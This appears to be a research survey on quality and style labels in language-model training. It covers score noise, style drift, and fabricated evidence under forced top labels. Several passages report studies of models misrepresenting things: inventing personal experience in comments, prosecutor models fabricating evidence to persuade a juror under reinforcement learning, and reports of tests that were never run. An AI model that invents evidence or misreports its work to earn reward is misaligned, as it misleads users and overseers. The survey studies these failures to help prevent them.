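At γ = 1, the label has its ordinary effect. Values above 1 further boost the tokens that the label makes more likely. With "Quality Score: 5" and γ = 1.5, the average grade GPT-4o gave to short passages rose from 5.67 to 6.45 out of 10 on history and from 8.20 to 8.69 on health. But with the same treatment, an ordinary model trained without quality scores rose from 5.68 to 7.04 on history, though it got slightly worse on health. The gains may therefore have come partly from the plain meaning of the words in the label.

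Exaggerating a label's effect too much can make the output absurd or incoherent. At γ = 4, with a label for fashion blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". See and colleagues had earlier found the same problem when they directly raised the probability of rare words to make a chatbot less bland. A moderate increase made it more engaging, but at the highest setting it answered someone studying law with fragments of several languages. When they instead trained the chatbot with labels for specificity, its replies covered a narrower range of specificity but stayed sensible, because every label matched replies that people had written.

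### Errors in the scores

Even with plenty of examples, the top label is only as reliable as the scores used to assign it. Cui and colleagues show another document, an answer to an algebra problem whose fraction has no denominator. The answer works through two guesses at the fraction and ends with a request for the missing part. The judge gave it full marks for educational value and accuracy, and 4 overall, so it received a "medium-high" label, one level above the complete and correct geometry worksheet.

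Suppose a score is the true quality of a text plus a random error:

score = quality + error

Texts with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have had lucky errors. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a text with a given score is

expected quality = average + r² × (score − average)

where r is the correlation between score and quality, and r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If half the variation is noise, r² is 0.5, and a text that scored 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average.

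This also weakens the case for reserving the top label for very few examples. The best-scored tenth of a collection averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean score, and the best-scored hundredth averages 2.67. If half the variance in scores is noise, narrowing the label from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises expected quality only from about 0.88 to 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and leaves the model a tenth as many examples of that label to learn from.

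How noisy real scores are depends on the judge. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduces the Writing Quality Benchmark, a set of 4,729 comparisons between two texts. Experts judged four of its five parts, and ordinary users judged the fifth. General models such as GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing or only a few points above it, and did worst when one text was by a human and the other by an AI. In one example, a model preferred an AI's version of a restaurant scene to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

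A reward model trained on professional writers' edits of AI drafts did much better, with 74 per cent. For texts drawn at random under the same bell-curve assumptions, the chance that the better text also gets the higher score is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

If half the variation in a judge's scores is noise, the judge is right exactly 75 per cent of the time. The specialised reward model is close to this case, in which 2 points of score correspond to 1 point of quality. A judge that is right 55 per cent of the time has an r² of about 0.02, so the same 2 points would correspond to about a twentieth of a point. These conversions are rough, because the benchmark's pairs were not drawn at random and the people who judged them also make mistakes.

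The general models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges. The bias toward AI text may well have lasted longer. In Rosmine's 2026 comparison, an AI judge preferred the output of large commercial models to human writing more than nine times out of ten. Neither result is much evidence about grading mathematics, where a judge can check the working. Better grading does seem to help there. The gain from comparing fine-tuning examples in pairs was only 0.7 points, but nothing except the labels had changed.

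Random errors of the same size everywhere make the top label less valuable, but they don't make it worse than the level below. Errors that vary in size between kinds of text can nearly do so. Suppose there are equal numbers of textbook chapters and poems, with the same average quality and a standard deviation of 1 point in true quality for each. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of half a point for chapters and 2 points for poems. If the top label goes to every text that scores at least 3 points above average, 96 per cent of the texts that get it are poems, most of them there by luck. The true quality of texts with the top label averages about 0.9 points above the mean. Texts at the level below, which scored between 1.5 and 3 points above average, are about 0.8 points better than the mean, and more than a third of them are chapters. Forcing the top label instead of the one below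 would then gain about a twentieth of a point in quality and shift the model's style towards poetry.

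## Can the model bring about what earned the high scores?

The top label can disappoint even when the scoring isn't noisy, because a text may deserve its high score for something that happened outside the text. Readers may upvote a product review because the reviewer used the product for a year, a research report because the experiment worked, or a news post because it appeared before the others. A model trained on these texts can imitate the writing, but it can't use the product, repeat the experiment or post earlier.

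When something other than the writing earned a high score, the damage depends on whether that cause shows in the wording. Being first barely shows, so some ordinary posts get the top label, which makes it a weaker guide to good writing. Writers do mention their experience and results, so text generated under the top label tends to include such statements too, and what was true in the training text becomes false in the output.

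### Invented evidence under high karma

Users of the discussion forum LessWrong vote on comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. In *Virtual Comments*, which grew out of conversations in August 2024, the essayist Gwern suggested that a language model could comment on unpublished drafts in the manner of well-known users, so that writers could address predictable objections before publishing. The model would train on the site's posts and comments and their karma, and the default prompt would ask for high karma. A reply to *Idea for LLM support for writing LessWrong posts*, the forum version of the proposal, reported that the site's team was already experimenting with something similar.

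Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, showed Gwern what a base model (one trained only to continue text) wrote when the prompt specified high karma. Highly rated comments often cite personal experience or published evidence, and the model made up both. Gwern imagines a post suggesting that some technique might help, followed by a generated comment under his name saying he had tried it more than a hundred times and it never worked. The comment would be valuable if it were true, but the technique might be so new that nobody could have tried it.

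This is an informal observation. Gwern doesn't count the false claims or compare them with what the model wrote at lower karma.

To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that 20 of 1,000 comments on new techniques come from people who tried the technique and mention it, and that 12 of these get the top label, as do 49 of the other 980. Then 2 per cent of all comments mention experience, but 12 of the 61 top-labelled ones do, or about 20 per cent. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will claim experience in 2 per cent of its comments when given no label and in about 20 per cent when given the top label. All of these claims are false, even if every comment in the training data was honest.

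Gwern calls this "an EDT-like problem". Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. In a standard objection, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the gene, even though not smoking wouldn't change a person's genes. High karma is likewise evidence that a commenter knew something worth reading. Typing "high karma" into a prompt doesn't supply that knowledge, but the model continues the text as if the knowledge were there.

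Gwern also suggests putting the karma after the comment, so that a program can discard comments with low predicted karma. This was meant to help because a model may not be able to write an excellent comment in a single attempt. Gwern doesn't present it as a cure for invented evidence, and it could make that problem worse. In the example above, a comment that mentions experience has a 60 per cent chance of the top label, and any other comment has a 5 per cent chance. If the model writes 20 comments without a label and the program keeps the one with the best prediction, the program will choose a false claim of experience whenever there is one. At least one of the 20 comments will contain such a claim 33 per cent of the time, so the program will choose false claims more often than the model makes them under the forced label.

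The proposal doesn't solve this problem. Gwern wants comments that rely only on reasoning, general knowledge or existing published comments, but is unsure how to ask for them through karma. The fallbacks are to use random karma values, or to generate comments at every combination of karma and agreement scores and perhaps have the model pick the best. To pick well, the model would still need a way to recognise false claims of experience.

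### High scores that came from luck

Game-playing models that follow a requested score, such as Decision Transformer, have a simpler version of the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates it with three actions that the recorded player chose equally often. The safe action always earns 1 point. A small gamble earns 1 point or loses 6 with equal chances, averaging −2.5. A large gamble averages −5, for instance by winning 5 points or losing 15 with equal chances.

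Suppose the recordings contain 100 plays of each action, and the user asks for 1 point. All 100 safe plays ended with 1 point, and so did 50 of the small gambles. The model therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time, and its average result is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

Asking for the highest recorded score is worse. Only the large gamble earned 5 points, so the model always takes it and averages −5. Imitating the recordings without requesting a score would have averaged about −2.2. More data can't help, because the model has already learned the correct frequencies. The method fails because it uses the winning gambles as examples of how to win, even though the same action lost just as often.

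Paster and colleagues prove when a request is reliable. A model that has learned the recordings perfectly will always achieve a requested score that occurs in them if, and only if,

p(next state | history, score) = p(next state | history)

Knowing the final score must not reveal anything more about how the environment behaved. The large gamble fails this test because it wins only half the time, but it won every time among the plays that scored 5.

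Their solution, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict the environment's random behaviour. It then labels each recording with its group's average score instead of its own. In the gambling example, the groups correspond to the three actions, with averages of 1, −2.5 and −5, so a request for 1 point always produces the safe action. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the ordinary method won at most 57 per cent of games, while ESPER won 81 per cent. Giving the ordinary method twenty times as much data made no difference.

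ESPER has to learn a model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that the grouping may fail where this model is hard to learn. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang and Schuurmans (2022) also aim to separate what the player controls from what it doesn't. They found an error in an earlier version of the ESPER proof, and the corrected guarantee requires a model that takes the whole history into account.

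For text, averaging could remove some of the luck of timing. A developer could estimate the average karma for comments at a given hour in a given community, and base the label on how far each comment exceeded it. But averaging wouldn't stop the model from inventing experience. Comments that report a real test might earn high karma on average, and not by luck, but the commenter knew something before writing that the model doesn't know.

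### When a model believes its own text

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this kind of hidden knowledge. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings that don't show what the expert knew. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in the recordings the opened box always held one. The two relevant probabilities are

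p(prize | box 1) = 1

p(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

The notation "do" means that someone set the choice from outside, so the choice is no longer evidence of where the prize is. An ordinary language model doesn't make this distinction, and treats its own earlier words as if an informed writer had written them. Once it has written "I've tried this", it continues as people who had tried it did, with dates, quantities and results.

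Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to requested goals. Choosing a goal is an action, so a model that treats the choice as an observation draws false conclusions about its situation. A forced quality label is such a goal, so the model gets false evidence first from the label and then from its own text.

They also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model imitated an expert who usually played the best machine. In one of three sample runs, it treated its own early choices as evidence of which machine was best, played a bad one 19 times out of 20, and won only 5 times. When the calculation treated the model's choices as interventions, the model explored more and moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

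This correction requires knowing what causes what, including the hidden facts behind the expert's choices, or having an expert watch the model during training and show what they would have done at each step. Neither is possible for an archive of comments whose writers are no longer available, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They expect little harm when the prompt already reveals the relevant facts, because the model then has less to infer from its own words.

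*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a solution that needs feedback instead of an expert. The researchers trained a small model on recordings of players who knew a 15-digit binary code for a padlock. Ten digits were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The model could learn only the ten fixed digits, but it predicted success after setting the rest, as though it knew them too. The researchers then had it play, marked its failed attempts as failures and trained it on the results. A measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, at 16 to 17 per cent, because it could learn little more than that it didn't know the full code.

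Feedback can also correct undue pessimism. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. A model asked to win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always go on to choose the other two diamonds and win. After one round of training on its own wins, it would start with a diamond half the time, and further rounds would bring that share closer to 100%. Similarly, a text model may avoid an ambitious structure that most writers failed to finish, even though the model could finish it when given the top label.

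In the same way, a developer could score a model's own comments and add them to the training data with new labels. That would work only if the scorer could detect that the claimed experience was false. Otherwise, the comment would get the top label, and the next round of training would make such false claims more likely.

Some evidence suggests that one fabrication leads to another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on model-written text, adjusting word probabilities only between one unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second fabrications. The researchers attribute this to a risky state during generation rather than to mistaken evidence about the writer, so the result supports the general pattern more than it supports Ortega and colleagues' explanation.

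### Training on votes and persuasion

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) studied votes directly, though with a reward model instead of a label. They trained a small language model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40 per cent of its parent's score. The model was right 71 per cent of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward to train six models with reinforcement learning (PPO), each once on ordinary chat data and once on Reddit conversations.

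Scott and Roberts's results are more mixed than their abstract, which reports that factuality fell in every condition. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all six models got worse when trained on ordinary chat. When trained on Reddit conversations, three got worse and the three Pythia models improved, two of them by a wide margin. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark, fell in all twelve cases, but never by more than 3 percentage points. Scott and Roberts argue that such small losses make forgetting an unlikely explanation for the drop in truthfulness, and that the votes favour something other than accuracy. The chat-data results support their argument best, because that training included no Reddit text and the models still became less truthful.

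Labels made from the same votes would favour the same comments, so that part of the finding should carry over. The size of the effect may differ, because training with labels should be less likely than PPO to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Repeating a popular misconception is also a different fault from inventing an experience.

Scott and Roberts also tested a reward model that was given the time and community in which each comment appeared. The extra information raised its accuracy in predicting votes by 3 to 4 per cent but made it a less dependable guide for training. A Falcon model's toxicity score fell from 0.058 before training to 0.041 with the text-only reward, but rose to 0.100 with the extra information. A Pythia model, however, became less toxic. A reward model that predicts scores more accurately therefore isn't necessarily a better guide to what a writer can do to earn them.

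Filtering is closer to labelling than PPO is. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained each on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. Another model checked the results for false or misleading claims:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
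|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Five of the six rates rose, though some of the changes were tiny. The increase for Qwen's sales pitches was about five texts in 1,024. The rate for Llama's social media posts fell, so preferred texts don't always contain more falsehoods.

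The increase was much larger under direct pressure to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended mainly on how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. These figures come from reinforcement learning, so they don't predict the effect of a label.

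Their analysis of 8,800 trial transcripts is more relevant to labels. Within the same case and prompt type, the juror tended to end up more convinced when a transcript contained invented evidence, and also when it used certain honest methods, such as logical argument. A developer who labelled these transcripts by the juror's final belief would find invented evidence over-represented under the top label.

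No published experiment appears to have measured how often a model invents facts when a user forces a top label based on votes or general quality. A fairly simple test would be to generate comments on the same posts under every label and under none, count the claims of personal experience, and check whether the cited sources exist and support the text. Until someone runs it, the case rests on Gwern's observation, the formal argument and results from other kinds of training.

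### Scores from a checker

One response is to change what earns the score, so that a checker verifies every claim and gives low scores to false ones. The top label would then mean "accurate" as well as "well received". The closest available measurement supports this idea. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained a small model to turn tables of facts into the opening sentence of a biography. The training sentences often included facts that weren't in the table, so each example got one of five labels for how much unsupported material it contained. At inference, the model always received the label for the least unsupported material.

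Fillippova tried two ways of scoring the examples. One measured the share of words in the sentence that didn't occur in the table. The other compared a model that could see the table with one that couldn't, and counted words that the first model failed to predict and the second found more likely. If seeing the table didn't help, the word probably came from elsewhere. Human raters gave these results:

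| Training | Faithful sentences | Fluent sentences | Table entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 51% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Label from word overlap | 76% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Label from comparing two models | 66% | 96% | 4.5 |

The label greatly reduced invented facts without making the sentences less fluent, and the second version left out no more facts than the unlabelled model. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data did worse on automatic measures, because the model omitted more of the table. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes a similar approach for dialogue, with labels for staying close to a source document and writing in an objective voice.

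These checkers compare the text with material that the model has at inference. Checking whether claims are true in the world wouldn't be enough. A commenter who really tested a technique a hundred times would pass such a check and get the top label, and the model could then make the same claim falsely. The score has to reward claims that the model can support from its prompt or its general knowledge. This may be partly why the top label worked so well in translation, where the source sentence contains nearly everything the translator needs.

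Checkers also make mistakes. *HARPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards good writing only when a checker finds no unsupported claims. If the checker misses an unsupported claim, the response can still get the writing reward, and if it wrongly flags a faithful response, that response gets no reward for good writing. The same checker judged the final results. With quality labels, a similar miss would give convincing fabrications the top label, and forcing that label during generation would then push the model to produce more of them.

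A checker can also discourage honesty about uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If "I haven't tested this" always scores below a lucky guess, the top label will still favour confident claims. To avoid this, the scoring would have to credit useful comments that state what the writer doesn't know.

A model with the right tools can check some outside facts. A coding model can run a program's tests before reporting that they pass, and a model with a search engine can read a source before citing it. The top label might then prompt the model to gather evidence, if the training examples show the test or search as well as the report. If they show only the report, the model can learn to write the report without running the test or search.

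## Can quality be raised without changing the style?

High scores are correlated with style as well as with invented experience. If ornate prose earns high scores more often than plain prose, forcing the top label will make a model write ornate prose more often, even when the user only wanted better plain prose. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift.

### How a quality label shifts the style

For a style s, the share of top-rated text written in that style is

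p(s | top) = p(top | s) × p(s) / p(top)

Here p(s) is how common the style is in the training text, and p(top | s) is how often text in that style gets the top label. Suppose a collection contains only two styles:

| Style | Share of the collection | Rated top within the style | Rated top, as a share of the collection | Share of all top-rated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 80% | 10% | 8% | 50% |
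| ornate | 20% | 40% | 8% | 50% |

A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly writes ornate text 20 per cent of the time without a label and 50 per cent of the time under the top label. The ratio of ornate to plain text rises from 1:4 to 1:1 because ornate text gets the top label four times as often as plain text does. If both styles got the top label equally often, forcing that label wouldn't change the ratio.

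The result doesn't depend on why ornate text scores higher. Raters may like the style itself, or people who write ornately may also check their facts more carefully. In the second case the shift brings a real improvement, but someone who wanted plain prose still gets the wrong style half the time.

Adjusting the predicted label instead of forcing the top one makes both the style shift and the improvement in quality smaller. If the user makes the top label four times as likely relative to the others, top-rated text rises from 16 to 43 per cent of the output and ornate text from 20 to 30 per cent. In this example, each additional percentage point of top-rated text adds about a third of a point of ornate text, whatever weights the user sets.

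The direct solution is to fix the style as well as the quality, so that the model samples from p(y | x, plain, top) and all of its output is plain. In a collection of 10,000 texts, 800 are both plain and top-rated, which may be enough to learn from. But the style can still shift within a label as broad as "plain", because the top-rated plain texts may be the least plain of them.

A narrower target reduces that problem but leaves fewer top-rated examples from each author. If an author has 50 texts and 10 per cent of them get the top label, the model has only five examples. If 1 per cent get it, the model probably has none. It then has to combine what it learned about the author from lower-rated texts with what it learned about the top label from other authors' texts.

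Combinations of this kind can work less well than familiar ones. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports tests in which a model followed two or three instructions at once, each represented by a trained token. With Qwen3-4B, the average score was 93.7 in the "seen" condition and 69.1 in the "unseen" one for two tokens, and 89.3 and 60.7 for three. Writing the instructions in words led to similar drops, so the weakness isn't limited to trained tokens. None of these scores measures how well a quality label combines with an author's style.

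The blog post *Trajectory-Conditioned SFT for writing Reddit Posts really well* illustrates what can change with the upvote count even when the prompt names the community. Its author fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Reddit posts, each preceded by its community and number of upvotes. When asked to announce a health app in a medical forum, the model wrote a straightforward announcement at 1 upvote. At 10, 100 and 1,000 upvotes, it added edits to the end of the post, and two of the three posts thanked readers for comments that nobody had made. Popular posts may well contain more edits of this sort. But the author gives only one sample per setting for each of two prompts and measured nothing, so the differences could be chance.

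### A test on figure captions

In one study, *Personalized Scientific Figure Caption Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied a quality label and measured both caption quality and closeness to the author's style. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write captions for figures in scientific papers. The model received the figure, the passages that discuss it, and up to three other figures from the same paper with the author's captions as examples of style. It learned to predict a quality score from 1 to 6 and then write the caption.

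At inference they either kept the predicted score or forced a 6. They measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that the generated caption and the author's own caption share in the same order, allowing gaps. They grouped the results by the quality of the author's own caption:

| Quality of the author's caption | Quality, predicted score | Quality, forced 6 | ROUGE-L, predicted score | ROUGE-L, forced 6 |
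|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.41 | 3.74 | 0.498 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 0.571 | 0.535 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 0.548 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 4.41 | 4.44 | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| 6 | 4.92 | 4.96 | 0.502 | 0.509 |

Forcing the top quality label, 6, raised quality in every group. When the author's caption was poor, quality rose most and overlap with that caption fell, but when it was good, both rose slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if improving a caption means moving away from a bad original and towards a good one. It also suggests that how much forcing the top label weakens the style match depends on the author being imitated, and that it may not weaken the match at all when that author is a careful writer.

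However, the gains are small. Even with the label fixed at 6, the average grade stayed between 3.4 and 5.0, so the label controlled quality only weakly. The labels came from a model trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's grades, and in earlier research such grades correlated at only 0.5 with those of doctoral students. Kim and colleagues also report no error bars, so differences of 0.03 in quality or 0.005 in overlap may be noise.

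ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of style. In another of their experiments, giving the model the paragraphs that explain the figures raised ROUGE-L from 0.355 to 0.545. Much of that rise must come from knowing what the figure shows, not from writing more like the author. Kim and colleagues point out that if the original caption is vague or incomplete, a more informative one will necessarily share fewer words with it. The lower overlap for poor captions may therefore mean that the model added content without changing the style.

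Repeating this test with human readers, or with an embedding model trained to recognise authors, would come much closer to an answer. The 2026 author-imitation experiment used human readers, and fine-tuning on an author's books improved both style and judged quality. However, the experiment had no quality label to vary.

### Scoring each style separately

A developer can remove the shift before training by grading texts only against others in the same style. In the two-style example, 16 per cent of all texts get the top label. If the developer instead gives it to the best 16 per cent of plain texts and the best 16 per cent of ornate ones, p(top | s) is the same for both styles. Ornate text then makes up 20 per cent of top-labelled text, as it does in the whole collection, so forcing the label doesn't change the mix of styles.

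But the label no longer stands for the same absolute quality. Only the best 10 per cent of plain texts met the old standard, so some plain texts that now get the label would have missed it. Among ornate texts, 40 per cent met the old standard, and more than half of these lose the label. About 70 per cent of the output under the new top label would meet the old standard, compared with 100 per cent under the old label and 16 per cent with no label. Someone who wants plain prose gets 1,280 examples instead of 800, but at a lower standard.

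Whether this is a loss depends on what the original scores measured. If raters scored ornate prose higher only because they liked the style, the new label removes a bias against plain prose. If the ornate texts were more accurate, the new label omits a real difference in quality.

Subtracting each style's average score is simpler than ranking within the style, but it works less well when scores vary more in some styles than in others. Most of the very high scores would still come from the styles with the widest spread. Ranking avoids this, but it needs enough texts in each style. For an author with 25 texts, the best 16 per cent is four texts, and a few grading mistakes could change which texts those are.

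The developer also has to decide what counts as one style. Text can be grouped by community or author using existing names, but sorting it into "plain" and "ornate" requires a classifier. Any style difference the classifier misses can still change with the quality label.

### Separate controls for style and quality

Instead of changing the scores, a developer can give the model several labels and let the user set each one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, did this at the chip company NVIDIA with seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They trained the system in four steps:

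1. They fine-tuned a language model to read a prompt and an answer and write a score from 0 to 9 for each attribute. This attribute predictor learned from human ratings of conversations in the Open Assistant collection.
2. The predictor scored other conversations, and rescored the original ones to smooth out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. They trained a second model to write each answer from the prompt and the scores. The scores themselves did not count in the loss.
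4. That model answered the training prompts with quality set to 9. The predictor scored the answers, and the model trained again on the results.

In the fourth step, they used only combinations of scores that occurred in the data, a simple precaution against asking for combinations with no examples.

Dong and colleagues tested their final 43-billion-parameter model on 80 varied prompts, with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and all other attributes set to 0. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the model's total was 104.2 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's. Training on the Open Assistant data without attribute scores had reached only 79.7 per cent, and adding the human scores raised this to 96.2. Twelve human judges also preferred the final model to ChatGPT-3.5, with an estimated win rate of 59 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Guanaco, a larger model whose training data was filtered to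 the best-rated Open Assistant replies, did nearly as well in GPT-4's scoring, at 102.4 per cent.

The controls for other traits worked to some extent. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, raising the toxicity score from 0 to 9 increased average toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues did not report whether changing the humour or toxicity score affected answer quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the controls were independent.

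The model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, against 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. SteerLM had no label for length, so a request for high quality could also produce longer answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which may have raised the model's score. They didn't measure length at lower quality settings, so the quality label may not have caused the extra length.

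*HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method with additional labels, including one for verbosity, so in principle a user could ask for an answer that is both very helpful and short. Merging the labels later removes this benefit. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) used the HelpSteer data to compare several ways of controlling a model, and chose the better answer by averaging the attribute scores. If verbosity counts towards that average, a longer answer can win without being more correct.

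A separate label also doesn't guarantee that the output will match it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM training doesn't explicitly enforce this. SteerLM 2.0 instead has the model generate several answers and trains it towards the distribution that the attribute scorer implies by Bayes' rule. The method's stability may also depend on training details. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a model trained with a different implementation of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from, and another language model assigned its text very low probability.

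Style controls can be much more specific than "humour". In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained a small model to follow up to 40 measurable features, such as sentence length and the use of sophisticated words. They hid a random selection of the features in each training example so that users could set any number of them. A user could measure these features in an author's writing and request the same values. Averaged over tests with 1 to 40 features, the model's squared error was 1.08, compared with 2.00 for a model with no controls and 1.58 for the best rival method. Human raters gave its text 4.6 out of 5 for fluency, the highest score of the four methods compared.

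Elgaar and Amiri observe that fewer texts satisfy a request as the user fixes more features, until perhaps only one or a handful remain. This leaves less room to improve quality. A writer can improve a paragraph in many ways while keeping its sentence length and vocabulary fixed, but fixing 40 features may rule out most of those improvements. The system has no quality label, so nobody has measured how quickly the options for improvement shrink as more features are fixed.

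### Letting the model place the style label

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) have a model switch between two ways of writing within the same text. They observe that base models write more varied stories, while models trained to follow instructions write more reliable but repetitive ones. For example, given a prompt about being the only person who remembers yesterday, an instruction-following model opened all three of its sample stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence".

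They generated training text by switching between the two kinds of model token by token. The instruction-following model supplied punctuation and the words it predicted with fairly high confidence, and the base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible. They put tags around the base model's passages and trained the instruction-following model on 12,000 such examples. At inference, the trained model generates the tags itself and so determines where its wording becomes more adventurous.

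As a comparison, they trained the same models on this kind of mixed text without the tags. These are averages over five models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Variety of plots | Coherence (of 5) | Relevance (of 5) | Writing quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.43 | 4.07 | 4.26 | 6.38 |
| Trained without tags | 0.45 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 5.92 |
| Trained with tags | 0.51 | 3.82 | 3.71 | 6.53 |

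A language model supplied the first three measures. The fourth comes from the reward model trained on professional writers' edits.

Training on the mixed text without the tags lowered coherence, relevance and writing quality. Adding the tags recovered much of that loss and made the plots more varied. This fits the argument that a label lets a model learn from two kinds of text without blending them.

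It is less clear whether the trained models write as well as the original models. Coherence and relevance fell for all five, while the writing quality score rose for four and fell for the largest Qwen3 model. This could be a change of style that the reward model scores higher and the language model judge scores lower. In comparisons covering 50 prompts, human judges found the trained LLaMA model's stories more creative 70.3 per cent of the time. But they agreed with one another on quality less often than chance would predict, so Sahu and colleagues left those judgements out.

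### When a control is too strong

The method of control matters as well as the label. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to make models write about a chosen concept: asking for it in the prompt, fine-tuning on 400 sentences about it, and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They tested 60 concepts on four models, with neutral prompts such as "Tell a story".

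With base models, activation steering that added a concept to the text also made it much less fluent. One model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. With instruction-following models, the text stayed fluent but steering barely added the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding the concept and keeping the text fluent, but worse at removing toxicity.

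*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) reports a similar problem with style. The paper's method raises the probability of word sequences typical of an author, and at high strength some outputs fell into meaningless repetition. Castillo and colleagues lost much less quality when they steered through a channel built into the model during pretraining. A quality or style label seen throughout training is more like their method and fine-tuning than like activation steering, so it is less likely to cause this kind of repetition.

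Fine-tuning a model on the carrot sentences, which another language model had written, was meant to change only the subject of its text, but it also changed the style. The fine-tuned model began a myth with "A long, dark night saw a lone carrot thrive". Macocco and colleagues describe such text as more ornate and attribute this to the style of the training sentences. They left deliberate control of style to future work. A quality label changes style in the same way, because the examples behind it share a style as well as a level of quality.

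In the same study, perplexity had no correlation with fluency. Repetitive nonsense gets a good score because it is easy to predict, while elaborate but fluent prose gets a bad one. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Using perplexity to check quality could therefore make a change of style look like a loss of quality, or hide a real loss.

### Choosing among outputs in the right style

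Reranking can keep the style fixed without any style label in training. The program generates several drafts, discards those in the wrong style and keeps the best of the rest. In the two-style example, only 8 per cent of drafts generated without a forced quality label are both plain and top-rated, so the program needs 12.5 drafts on average to find one. Combining reranking with a forced top label reduces the average to two, because every draft is then top-rated and half are plain. These figures assume that the label works perfectly and that the program can recognise both style and quality.

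Rare styles require more drafts. If an author's style makes up one top-rated text in a thousand, the program would need to generate about 1,000 drafts under the top label to find one in that style. Adding samples of the author's writing to the prompt would reduce this number, so reranking usually comes after an attempt to match the style.

The rule for choosing matters too. In one comparison in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), a language model judge scores two or three drafts for closeness to an author's style and for how well they do the task. The program keeps the draft with the highest value of

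0.5 × style + 0.5 × quality

With equal weights, a draft that loses 1 point on style but gains 2 on quality scores higher overall. A user who puts style first would instead set a minimum style score and choose the highest-quality draft that meets it. If no draft does, the program has to generate more or lower the minimum.

The judge in that comparison also has the author's own text for the same task and uses it as the standard for both scores. Nobody has that text when asking for something new, so the result suggests what a very well-informed choice could achieve. Judging quality against the author's text also mixes quality with style matching again, since a draft that improves on the original may lose points for differing from it.

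### Scores that ignore style

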